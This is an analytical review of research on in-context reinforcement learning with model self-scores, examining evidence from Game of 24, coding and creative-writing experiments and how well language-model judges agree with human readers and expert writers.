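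The models' most common mistake was to claim that a puzzle had no solution, although every puzzle had one. After making this claim, a model was more likely to make it again on later puzzles. Earlier models often broke the rules or miscalculated, but the reasoning models did so less. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports a similar pattern for o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, whose success rate fell from 73% on easier puzzles to 27% on harder ones even though it made no mistakes in calculating its expressions.

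These results suggest that reasoning models are good at checking a finished expression and worse at deciding whether a solution exists. Neither study tested the models separately as judges, so the evidence is indirect.

A gap between checking and solving therefore remained for reasoning models in 2025, but rechecking a finished answer could exploit only part of it. Checking can reveal that a submitted expression is wrong, but a model that has given up needs to search further, and a low score helps only by prompting another attempt. Someone who knows that every puzzle is solvable can always ask for that attempt, but this knowledge comes from the design of the test.

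The gap is easier to use with cheaper models that don't reason at length. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) tested a search method on Game of 24 with GPT-4o-mini and no outside verifier. The method solved 90% of the puzzles in an average of 44.9 search steps, while Wan and colleagues had measured 39% for the same model's first answers. The two studies used different set-ups, but the difference suggests that search can greatly improve results without an outside verifier. Another search method, in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), solved 81 of 100 puzzles with about 15,300 tokens.

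Countdown is a harder version of the puzzle that changes the target and sometimes uses more numbers. Specialized models have nearly solved it with four numbers. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy after long training on the task. Five numbers are much harder. A purpose-trained model in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) reached 44.4%, compared with 7.4% for LLaMA-13B, an older language model.

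Checking a finished expression gets only slightly harder as the puzzle grows. Going from four numbers to six adds only two operations to the check, but it raises the number of routes that use all the numbers from 3,888 to about 21 million if every intermediate result is allowed. Judging whether the target is still reachable gets harder because there are more routes to rule out. On larger puzzles, a final check should therefore keep its advantage over generation, but scores for early steps should become less reliable unless the judge does more computation.

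A model may have some information about whether it is on the right track without being able to use it well. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million weights) to solve six-number Countdown and write out its dead ends. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers did better than chance early in an attempt, and near the end they could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

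Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its internal activity in the directions associated with correct answers, but none of these directions helped consistently. This shows that a signal that detects likely failures may not help the model avoid them. The same signal might still be useful for choosing among attempts, which is closer to what a self-score does.

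Outside number puzzles, strong models can still be better at checking than at solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of their own solutions to very difficult maths problems, and human annotators determined which steps were right. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, which it could not have done by approving every step, since the two shares would then be equal.

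But judges of ordinary maths answers can still be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard set of maths problems. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one result cited in the review, nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

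## Whether the reward itself causes the improvement

An accurate judge helps only if the generator uses its scores. Besides scores, the ICRL prompt for Game of 24 contains earlier attempts and an instruction, and the model gets 50 tries at each puzzle. The number of tries alone can't explain why ICRL solved 90% of the puzzles, because Best-of-N also had 50 tries and solved 49%. The remaining possible explanations are the scores, the earlier attempts and the instruction.

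### Removing one part at a time

Song and colleagues ran five ablations on Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. They plotted the results as curves and described the main differences in words, but gave no table of final percentages.

| Version | What the generator receives | Best-so-far result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | All attempts, their scores and an instruction | Among the best |
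| Exploitation only | The same, but the instruction always asks for a higher reward | Among the best |
| No instruction | All attempts and scores | Not listed among the best |
| Short context | Only the last three attempts with scores, and an instruction | Lower |
| Zero rewards | All attempts, a score of 0 for everything, and an instruction | Lower |
| Exploration only | All attempts, no scores, and an instruction to differ from them | Significantly lower |

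The exploitation-only result shows that asking the model for a higher reward is enough, without an explicit instruction to try something different. This may be because low scores already discourage repetition.

The short-context result shows that the older attempts help, but this ablation removes the attempts and their scores together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. A generator that sees only three attempts can repeat a mistake from five rounds ago, whether or not the missing attempts had scores.

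Replacing the rewards with zeros comes closest to testing the scores themselves, because the attempts and the instruction stay in the prompt. The drop in performance suggests that the scores matter. However, the zeros not only remove information but also mark every step as a failure, including good openings such as 10 − 4 = 6 for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each run also adds its own attempts to the prompt, so a worse attempt in round 5 appears in every later round. The final gap therefore includes both the direct effect of the scores and the effect of worse earlier attempts.

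Song and colleagues rely most on the exploration-only result. They argue that if ICRL worked only by producing varied answers and counting the best one, a model told to vary its answers should do equally well without scores. But the exploration-only version also lacks the exploitation rounds. Its instruction asks for steps completely different from every earlier attempt, so a model that follows it can't repair an attempt that was nearly right. In the sample buffer, for example, the model would have to abandon the third attempt's two good steps along with the bad one. The instruction could therefore account for some of the drop in performance.

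The generator can also learn much from an unscored attempt. The third attempt ends with "= 10", not 24, so it clearly failed. A score adds more information for an opening such as 10 + 4 = 14, which only a search can rule out.

### What the 90% counts

The 90% is a best-so-far figure, and SymPy identified the correct answers for both ICRL and Best-of-N. The comparison is therefore fair, but it shows only that correct answers appeared more often under ICRL, not that the self-scores identified them.

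If every attempt had the same 4.5% chance of success on every puzzle, 50 attempts would be enough for a best-so-far figure of 90%. GPT-4.1's single short answers already succeeded 6% of the time, but the successes were repeatedly on the same puzzles. In principle, a loop could reach 90% by spreading the same number of successes over more puzzles, without improving the average answer.

The current-attempt curves count against that explanation, since ICRL Preset also came out highest on them. They are also a fairer guide for someone without SymPy, who could take the answer from a fixed round. That user would probably do better to stop at round 49 than at round 50, because Preset gives the exploration instruction in even-numbered rounds. At attempt 50, the model is therefore told to discard every earlier step, even if attempt 49 was correct.

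Alternatively, the program could return the attempt with the highest self-score. The judge's false acceptance rate would then determine how much of the 90% remains. Suppose that one of the 50 attempts is right and the judge's errors are independent. At the 10.4% rate that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4 without reasoning, the judge would accept about five of the 49 wrong attempts. At the 0.2% rate they measured with step-by-step reasoning, it would accept at least one wrong attempt in only about 9% of such runs.

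The judge in the ICRL experiment has room to reason, so the lower rate may be the better guide. But the judge scores only the three steps and never separately checks the final expression, so an attempt with three valid steps and a wrongly copied expression would get full marks.

### Whether the generator responds to the scores

Song and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-32B, an open model, responds internally to scores on the creative writing task. They put five earlier passages into each prompt and labelled each passage 1 or 10 at random. They measured how the labels changed the activity of 2,048 attention heads, the parts of the network that control how strongly each piece of earlier text influences the next. Attention correlated with the labels to a statistically significant degree in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those 597 heads, 249 gave more attention to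 passages labelled 10 and 348 to passages labelled 1.

Because the labels were random, the pattern can't come from real differences in quality, so the number itself affects the model's attention. But with 500 observations per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is statistically significant, and at that level the label explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The test also doesn't measure whether the next passage improves.

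In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the reward affects results. They kept the basic ICRL loop and changed only the scores in the prompt, which were true, flipped (the best attempt gets the worst score and vice versa), random or absent. The main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had 50 rounds on each of 40 tasks from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the true score was the share of tests that a program passed. It also had ten rounds on each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks.

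All four versions did better than independent sampling. Random scores and no scores gave nearly the same curves as true scores, and even flipped scores reduced performance only slightly. These results come close to directly contradicting the claim that the reward drives the improvement.

The experiment can't exclude a moderate effect. These are the differences in the final round, with true scores as the starting point:

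| Benchmark | Advantage over random scores (95% interval) | Advantage over no scores (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 points (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 points (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 points (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 points (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 points (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 points (−6.7 to 10.6) |

The intervals that Kwon and colleagues report are wide enough to include a benefit of several points from true scores. For comparison, ICRL Preset's whole lead over Best-of-N on ScienceWorld was 13 points (88 compared with 75) in Song and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model and the best-so-far measure.

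In another experiment, six models received the same five stored attempts under each scoring condition, so that differences in the record could not build up. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 beat independent sampling and also did better with true scores than with both random and flipped ones. Another 133 beat independent sampling but failed the second test. This count probably understates the role of scores, because it treats ties as evidence against them. If the scores had no effect and ties never occurred, true scores would come first at least a third of the time, or in about 49 of the 147 cases that beat independent sampling.

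### Copying from the record

If the scores do so little, something else in the record must cause the improvement. Kwon and colleagues argue that the model mostly imitates what it is shown. They measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program with the same structure as one of ten earlier programs for the same problem. It did so 16.3% of the time when given only the problem, 34.3% when also given the ten programs, and 30.5% when given the programs with their true scores.

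They also measured the effect on probability. For a stored program $\tau$ and a store $\mathcal{M}$, they computed

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau \mid \mathcal{M} \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the program's tokens. For the lowest-scoring program in the store, $\Delta$ was 0.416 without scores. Seeing a bad program therefore made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely, on a geometric average. Its true low score reduced $\Delta$ to 0.360, and a false label as the best program raised it to 0.474.

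The model moved slightly in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the score has at most 14% of the effect of showing the program, based on the change from no label to a false one. The full difference between a true and a false label is 0.114, or about 27% of the effect of showing the program. By this measure, the score still has the smaller effect, but a larger one than they estimate.

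Instructions did little to stop the copying. Even when instructed not to imitate repeated failures and to try a different direction, the model matched a stored program about 30% of the time. Scoring every program 0 reduced this only to about 27%. The order of the attempts mattered more than their scores. Moving the best program to the end of the store raised the model's rate of reproducing it from 3.0% to more than 13%.

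This is a concern for Game of 24, where the record consists mostly of failures until the model solves the puzzle. If GPT-4.1 copied in the same way, it would tend to repeat openings that had already failed. But ICRL succeeded far more often than independent attempts, so any such tendency can't have been decisive.

The record can help even when it doesn't make sense. On MBPP+, scrambled programs worked about as well as intact ones (average scores of 0.243 and 0.245), while programs for a different problem cut the average to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from the general look of real attempts at the right task. But a scrambled program keeps most of its useful parts, such as function names and formulas, so the result doesn't show that content is irrelevant.

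These findings don't directly apply to the 90% result on Game of 24. Kwon and colleagues used smaller or cheaper models than GPT-4.1 and showed them at most ten attempts at a time on the programming tasks. They gave each program a single score, whereas Game of 24 has a score for every step, which the generator can use to decide which part to keep. Kwon and colleagues also measured the average result in each round, while the ablations of Song and colleagues focus on the best result so far. Still, if accurate outside scores add little to a record of attempts, separate evidence is needed to show that less accurate self-scores help.

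### When altered rewards destroy the gain

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern on a different kind of task. The models sorted short messages into categories, such as 77 types of bank customer query. In each round, the model chose a category for a new message and received feedback in words on whether the choice was right. With this feedback, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank queries rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the gain almost disappeared.

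The contrast makes sense if a score matters most when it contains information the model can't work out from the attempt. Monea and colleagues also replaced the category names with meaningless labels, such as "label" followed by a number. A model can learn which number stands for a declined transfer only from the feedback. Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a task with 150 such labels, and without feedback the models did not improve. In the programming tasks, by contrast, a model can often see what is wrong with an old program by reading it.

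A self-score on Game of 24 falls between these cases. It contains no fact the generator lacks, but it can store the result of a search that the generator would otherwise have to repeat. If this account is right, self-scores should help most on early steps, where checking takes the most work, and hardly at all on the last step. But the judge is also most likely to be wrong on early steps.

Monea and colleagues also found that one version of their method, which puts a random selection of past rounds into each prompt, kept learning when 10% of the feedback was inverted. This supports the claim that a noisy score can be good enough. But random errors are easier to average out than those of a judge that mis-scores the same kind of position every time.

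Monea and colleagues' models learned best when the program kept only the successes. When failures were included, the simplest version of the method did not learn effectively. Song and colleagues deliberately keep failures in the buffer. An unsolved puzzle has no complete successes to keep, so the generator has to learn from failures that contain some good steps. Monea and colleagues did not test that kind of partial credit.

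The wording of the feedback may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. When Kwon and colleagues replaced numbers with phrases such as "partial success" on ScienceWorld, flipping the feedback did noticeably more harm than flipping the numbers had. Models may therefore respond more strongly to feedback in words than to the bare numbers that ICRL prompting uses.

### Abstracts of unseen papers

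The strongest evidence that ICRL can learn from numbers comes from the test in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for papers it had never seen. ICRL scored 0.59 on ROUGE-recall, which measures the wording shared with the real abstract, and beat independent attempts, Self-Refine (0.45) and Reflexion (0.46).

The model could not have recalled the abstracts from memory, but it could change a phrase and keep the change if the score rose. Each score gave the model some information about a text it could not see, and that information accumulated over 200 scores.

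A self-score could not serve this purpose, because the model has no access to the words the real authors chose. The result therefore supports learning from informative scores but gives no evidence about self-scores.

The test also lacks a run with random or missing scores. ROUGE-recall doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts tend to score higher, and the description of the set-up mentions no length limit. If the abstracts got longer as the record grew, some of the rise would have happened even if the model learned nothing from the scores. Repeating the test with random scores would show how much of the rise happens without that learning.

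### Random rewards in training

A model can also improve without informative scores when rewards are used to change its weights. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could improve some models' reasoning even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its development. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

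In the random condition, a coin toss decides whether each answer earns a reward, so the reward contains no information about which answers are right. Early in OLMo-2's development, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Near the end of its main training phase, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the model had begun to train on a more selective mix of text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

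The eight runs varied widely, with four ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 versions from this later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Picking the best run would require the correct answers, just as best-so-far success on Game of 24 requires SymPy.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the model already had useful behaviour that it did not reliably show, and that some random updates happened to strengthen it. In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

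Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suspected a detail of the training algorithm that favours answers the model already finds likely, which would make the effect similar to sharpening. Others attributed it to test problems in the training data, or to wrong rewards harming stronger models less. Mao and colleagues' results on new problems show that memorization can't fully explain the effect. They also trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the later version gained more on average, so answer quality can't fully explain it either.

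A rise in accuracy after training on self-scores does not establish that the scores were informative. The same model might have improved with random rewards, and testing this requires a training run that uses them.

### The missing controls

No published comparison on Game of 24 isolates the effect of the self-score. The most direct control would keep the same attempts but shuffle the scores among the steps. In the sample buffer for 4, 9, 10 and 13, three of the nine step scores are 3 and six are 0, so a random shuffle has a 1 in 84 chance of putting all three 3s back on their original steps. If GPT-4.1 did as well with shuffled scores as with real ones, the judge's verdicts could not be causing the improvement.

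The cleanest way to run this test is to keep the stored attempts the same, as Kwon and colleagues did, and sample many next attempts under each set of scores. A full 50-round run would then show whether small differences grow.

In Game of 24, a short program can give every step its true score. Comparing the results from true scores with those from self-scores would measure how much the judge's mistakes reduce performance. Using scores from a different model of similar accuracy would test whether a judge is less useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator.

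The evaluation should also measure how well the loop performs when a user doesn't have SymPy. For each puzzle, the program should return the attempt with the highest self-score, break ties by a preset rule, and count only that answer. Best-of-N should select its answers the same way. This comparison would need no new attempts if the original attempts and scores were saved.

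## Whether a model's scores for creative writing track quality

For creative writing, no program can supply the true scores that such tests need. Human readers can score the writing instead, but they often disagree, and they may be judging different qualities. A coherent passage, one whose parts fit together, may not be the one most readers would choose. A popular story may also lack the originality and craft that expert writers look for. A model's scores for its own writing could track one of these qualities but not the others.

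### Votes on plans and passages

*Tree of Thoughts* tested GPT-4 on 100 sets of four random sentences. GPT-4 first wrote several short plans for a passage, then compared them and voted five times on which was most promising. It then wrote several passages from the winning plan and chose among them the same way. *Tree of Thoughts* uses votes here on the grounds that a passage's coherence is hard to score directly and easier to judge by comparison.

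GPT-4 also graded the finished passages from 1 to 10. The average grade was 6.19 when GPT-4 wrote the passage directly, 6.93 when it wrote one plan first, and 7.56 with voting. Each passage's grade was the mean of five scores, which were usually close together. The grades were therefore consistent but not necessarily accurate, because a model that misjudges coherence could make the same mistake five times.

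Since GPT-4 wrote, chose and graded the passages, the higher grades could reflect only its own preferences. To check, some of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of passages, one written from a single plan and one chosen by voting, without knowing which was which. They found the passage chosen by voting more coherent in 41 pairs, the single-plan passage more coherent in 21, and the two similar in 38. If the readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

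This is the best evidence from either creative writing experiment that a model's own judgement can improve a text for human readers. The other method planned and wrote once, which is equivalent to picking a plan and a passage at random, so the votes most likely caused the difference. But the readers had helped to develop the method, and they judged only coherence.

A simpler method than voting raised GPT-4's grades just as much. GPT-4 judged whether its passage was "perfectly coherent" and rewrote it if not. This raised the average grade for direct writing from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the 7.56 for voting, and raised the average for voting to 7.91. The human comparison did not include these rewritten passages, so GPT-4's grades are the only evidence that they were better.

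### The ICRL experiment

Song and colleagues ran ICRL prompting on 100 problems of the same kind. In one, GPT-4.1 had to connect an emergency over missing cereal milk, a tug-of-war with Grandpa Joe in a hospital, a man who pours rocks into the dungeon of his mind, and the sentence "I'm a living furnace." The loop again ran for 50 rounds. The reward was GPT-4.1's own score for how coherent the text was compared with the fixed paragraph about dawn.

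The judge's instructions are to be strict and to give high scores only to text clearly better than the paragraph about dawn. That paragraph is fixed at 5, so an ordinary passage should not get full marks, which leaves room for later passages to score higher.

A more serious weakness is that the judge's prompt includes the paragraph about dawn and the new text but not the four required sentences, so the judge can't check whether the passage uses them. A story that left out the required sentence about cereal milk might be easier to make coherent, and could score higher than one that followed the instructions.

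### The length-controlled win rate

The true measure, AlpacaEval 2, reports a length-controlled win rate. Language models that compare two responses tend to favour the longer one, so AlpacaEval estimates how often a method would win if both responses were equally long. It fits a statistical model to the verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\, g(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \delta_x\big).$$

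Here $\theta$ is the difference in strength between the two methods, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their responses, and $\delta_x$ allows for differences between prompts. The function $g$ limits the influence of very large differences in length, $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Removing the length term and averaging over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, which would be 50% for two equally good methods.

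The correction deals only with length, so if the judge also favours ornate wording or a neat moral at the end, that preference remains in the result.

ICRL beat all four alternatives:

| Opponent | Passage that the opponent submitted | ICRL's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Highest self-score of 50 | 59.5% | 3.5 |
| Long reasoning | Its only response | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| Self-Refine | Passage from round 50 | 86.3% | 3.0 |
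| Best-of-N | Highest self-score of 50 | 93.8% | 1.0 |

ICRL's entry was its passage from round 50, whatever its score. In this respect the result is more useful than the 90% on Game of 24, because it measures a passage that a user would receive. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance, since even the narrowest lead, over Reflexion, is 2.7 standard errors above 50%.

### Whether the self-score earned the wins

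Best-of-N relies on the self-score more directly than any other method in the table, and it did worst. If GPT-4.1's coherence score tracked what the AlpacaEval judge prefers, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 passages should have helped considerably.

Best-of-N picked from 50 passages by self-score, yet it lost to ICRL more often than the single long response did. If each method has a fixed strength, like a chess rating, the win rates against ICRL imply that the long response would beat Best-of-N about 81% of the time. The longer reasoning may explain some of that gap, but selecting by self-score did not close it.

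One possible explanation is that the scores are too coarse. The judge can give only ten grades, so several of the 50 passages may share the highest one, making the choice among them arbitrary. Another is that coherence is only a small part of what the AlpacaEval judge rewards. Self-Refine's results fit this second explanation. Its coherence scores initially matched ICRL's, but its passage from round 50 lost about 86% of the time.

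Song and colleagues ran ICRL and Self-Refine for another 50 rounds. ICRL's coherence scores kept rising, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then fell, probably because its prompt had become so long. The model was scoring its own passages, so we can't conclude from these scores that ICRL's later passages were better to read.

The ablations on this task have the same limitation, because Song and colleagues reported only self-scores for them, not win rates. ICRL's wins could therefore come partly from having 49 earlier passages in the prompt, whatever their scores.

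No human readers compared the outputs. Song and colleagues defend using AlpacaEval instead by citing a correlation of up to 0.98 with human judgements. That figure comes from ranking whole models over many everyday requests, where mistakes in single verdicts can average out, so it does not show that the judge would agree with a reader about two particular stories.

### Smaller leads with open models

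ICRL's large lead over Self-Refine mostly disappeared when Song and colleagues tested open models. This table shows how often each method beat ICRL, again corrected for length. The GPT-4.1 row repeats the earlier results, but as the other methods' win rates instead of ICRL's.

| Model | Single response | Reflexion | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% (long reasoning) | 40.5% | 13.7% |
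| Qwen3-32B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 1.2% | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 25.0% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 | 10.9% | 33.3% | 52.0% |

ICRL is the reference in every row, so its score is 50% by definition. With Phi-4, Self-Refine scored slightly higher than ICRL, which contradicts the paper's statement that ICRL outperformed it in all settings. If the standard errors are similar to those for GPT-4.1, the results for Phi-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B without reasoning are compatible with a tie.

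Repeated attempts still did much better than a single response with every model. But written criticism worked about as well as numerical scores in three of the four open-model tests. So the evidence that numerical scores are better feedback for creative writing is much weaker than the GPT-4.1 result suggests.

Storing more past attempts also made little difference. When Song and colleagues increased Qwen3-32B's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Self-Refine's share against ICRL fell from 46.3% to 44.4%.

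### Whether models can recognize coherence

GPT-4.1 scores its own writing only for coherence, so whether its scores track quality depends on how well models judge coherence and how much coherence matters to readers. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models judge coherence as part of its Torrance Test for Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about a short story on things such as coherence, pacing, originality and character development.

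Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the coherence question, kappa between the model and the majority of three expert writers was −0.01 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and −0.17 for Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. The models had to list relevant features of the story before they answered, so they could reason before giving a verdict.

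This seems to conflict with *Tree of Thoughts*, where GPT-4's votes led to passages that readers found more coherent, but the tasks differed. GPT-4 compared short passages written for the same prompt, while the experts' question required a separate verdict on each story, and the stories averaged 1,400 words. The experts also interpreted coherence broadly, failing stories for clichés and unsatisfying endings as well as for contradictory details and jumps in time.

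Kappa is exactly 0 when a judge gives the same answer for every story, even if that answer is usually right. This may also explain some of the low values. A model that called every story coherent, for example, would score 0, and its answers would be useless for choosing between stories.

Newer models do well on more concrete questions. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers labelled 100 stories by hand for features such as genre, tone, completeness and whether the story followed its prompt. A model judge agreed with these labels 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. People agreed more often on the quality questions, where the judge matched the labels slightly less often than a second person would.

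A judge of this kind could probably tell whether a passage used its four required sentences. In the ICRL experiment, a simple text comparison or a longer judging prompt would have fixed any failure to do so.

Coherence may still be a poor guide to which stories people enjoy. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum. In each pair, one story had received more votes from users than the other. The winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, and many of the losers felt dry. Some losing stories were incoherent, but incoherence did not generally distinguish losers from winners.

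Coherence probably matters more in the four-sentence task, where the required endings are unrelated. Once a passage connects them, however, the version with the higher coherence score may not be the one readers would prefer.

### What ordinary readers prefer

*LitBench* also measured how well model judges predict readers' votes. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs with a clear difference in votes. The more popular story in each pair was the newer one, so extra time to collect votes can't explain its lead. They balanced the pairs for length because the more popular story was otherwise the longer one about 65% of the time.

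Random guessing would be right for half of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, was right for 73%, and GPT-4.1, the judge in the ICRL experiment, was right for 70.2%. Three small open models scored 58% to 66%. Models that the researchers trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%.

Forum votes are an imperfect measure of taste because users may vote for social reasons and the forum's readers are not typical of readers generally. Even so, an untrained judge that agrees with the votes 70% of the time has learned something about what people enjoy.

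That ability did not carry over to stories written by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their trained judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 online workers compared the two. The workers preferred the story the judge ranked higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the workers no more often than chance.

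The comparison somewhat favours the trained judge, because the pairs were those it considered most different. But the comparison is closer to ICRL's situation than the test on forum stories is, because GPT-4.1 has to rank its own fluent answers to one prompt, which probably differ less than stories by two people.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar weakness after removing the most obvious signs of quality. It collected creative texts from 20 models and excluded those with serious language errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then rated creativity, style and emotional effect. The final set has 1,800 pairs (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese), and in every pair at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

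Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9% on these pairs, and the best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English. Most standard reward models, which learn from human preferences to output a score, were also close to chance, with an average of 52.7%. The paper concludes that such models have learned mainly to spot errors.

If that is right, a self-score should help more with early drafts, which may contain obvious errors, than with later ones. By round 50 of the ICRL experiment, GPT-4.1's drafts may have had few such errors left.

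### Whether reasoning helps a judge of writing

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 a far better judge of finished Game of 24 expressions, but its effect on judging stories is much less clear. The best judge in *Beyond Correctness* was a small reward model that reasons before choosing, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. But two other reward models that also reason first scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general-purpose reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

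Fein and colleagues saw reasoning do harm. When they trained judges to explain their choice before making it, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

A likely reason for the difference is that arithmetic has a set procedure. A model that writes out each operation will usually find the value of an expression, and that value shows whether the answer is correct. A model can also list a story's strengths and weaknesses, but the list doesn't determine how much each should count. Reasoning can even draw attention to features that are easy to describe but matter little to readers.

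### What readers and judges mean by creativity

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum with 100 stories by five models. People and a model judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written it.

The human raters saw little difference between the human and AI stories. Their average creativity scores were 3.16 for human stories and 3.27 for AI stories, a gap that could easily be chance. The model judge gave human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity and every AI story the maximum of 5. It also gave every AI story full marks for originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value.

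If a judge gives every candidate the same score, Best-of-N is no better than choosing at random. Song and colleagues' strict instructions and fixed reference paragraph are a sensible precaution against this, but they don't ensure that differences in score reflect differences in quality.

The judge's scores for the human stories did vary, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with the readers' ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration (the amount of detail in a story), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means the judge and the readers would order two stories the same way about 61% of the time.

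The judge's creativity scores also seemed to reflect something different from readers' ratings. They were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise, while readers' creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. A loop guided by such a judge would tend to add detail, whether or not readers found the result more creative.

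The same study partly answers whether predictable stories are better, which matters if a model uses its own log-probability as the reward. Tutone and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. Readers rated more predictable stories slightly higher, with perplexity correlating at −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration. A preference for likely text may help a little with readability. However, these correlations compare stories for different prompts, and they are far too weak to support choosing the most predictable version of a story.

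### What expert writers value

Experts saw a much larger gap between human and AI stories. In the 2023 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten experts, including writing teachers, literary agents and professional writers, to assess 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts assessed each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with about 9% for GPT-3.5 and about 30% for GPT-4 and Claude.

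This does not by itself show that experts are harder to please than the readers in Tutone and colleagues' study. *New Yorker* stories have passed a demanding selection, while anyone can post a story on Reddit. The AI stories in the later study also came from newer models.

The experts agreed moderately on single questions (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.41) and more strongly on how many of the 14 tests a story passed (correlation 0.69). Literary merit therefore isn't purely a matter of personal taste, at least among people with similar training. But the experts who designed the tests mostly had a background in literary fiction, so the tests may undervalue other traditions.

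On average, the models agreed with the experts about as much as they would by chance, with kappas of 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. GPT-4 did best on originality of thought, with a kappa of 0.31. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that reliable automatic tests could guide a loop such as Self-Refine, but none of these models was a good enough judge for that.

Later models improved, though unevenly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five sets of paired texts into the Writing Quality Benchmark. Experts chose the better text in four sets, and ordinary users chose it in the fifth. The table shows how often three OpenAI models and a small model that the researchers trained on experts' edits agreed with the human choice.

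| Pairs | Who chose | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | Trained on experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | Experts | 7.5% | 25.8% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | Experts | 56.2% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs, some edited by experts | Experts | 37.8% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 47.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers | Ordinary users | 55.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
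| Average of the five sets | | 40.9% | 51.7% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

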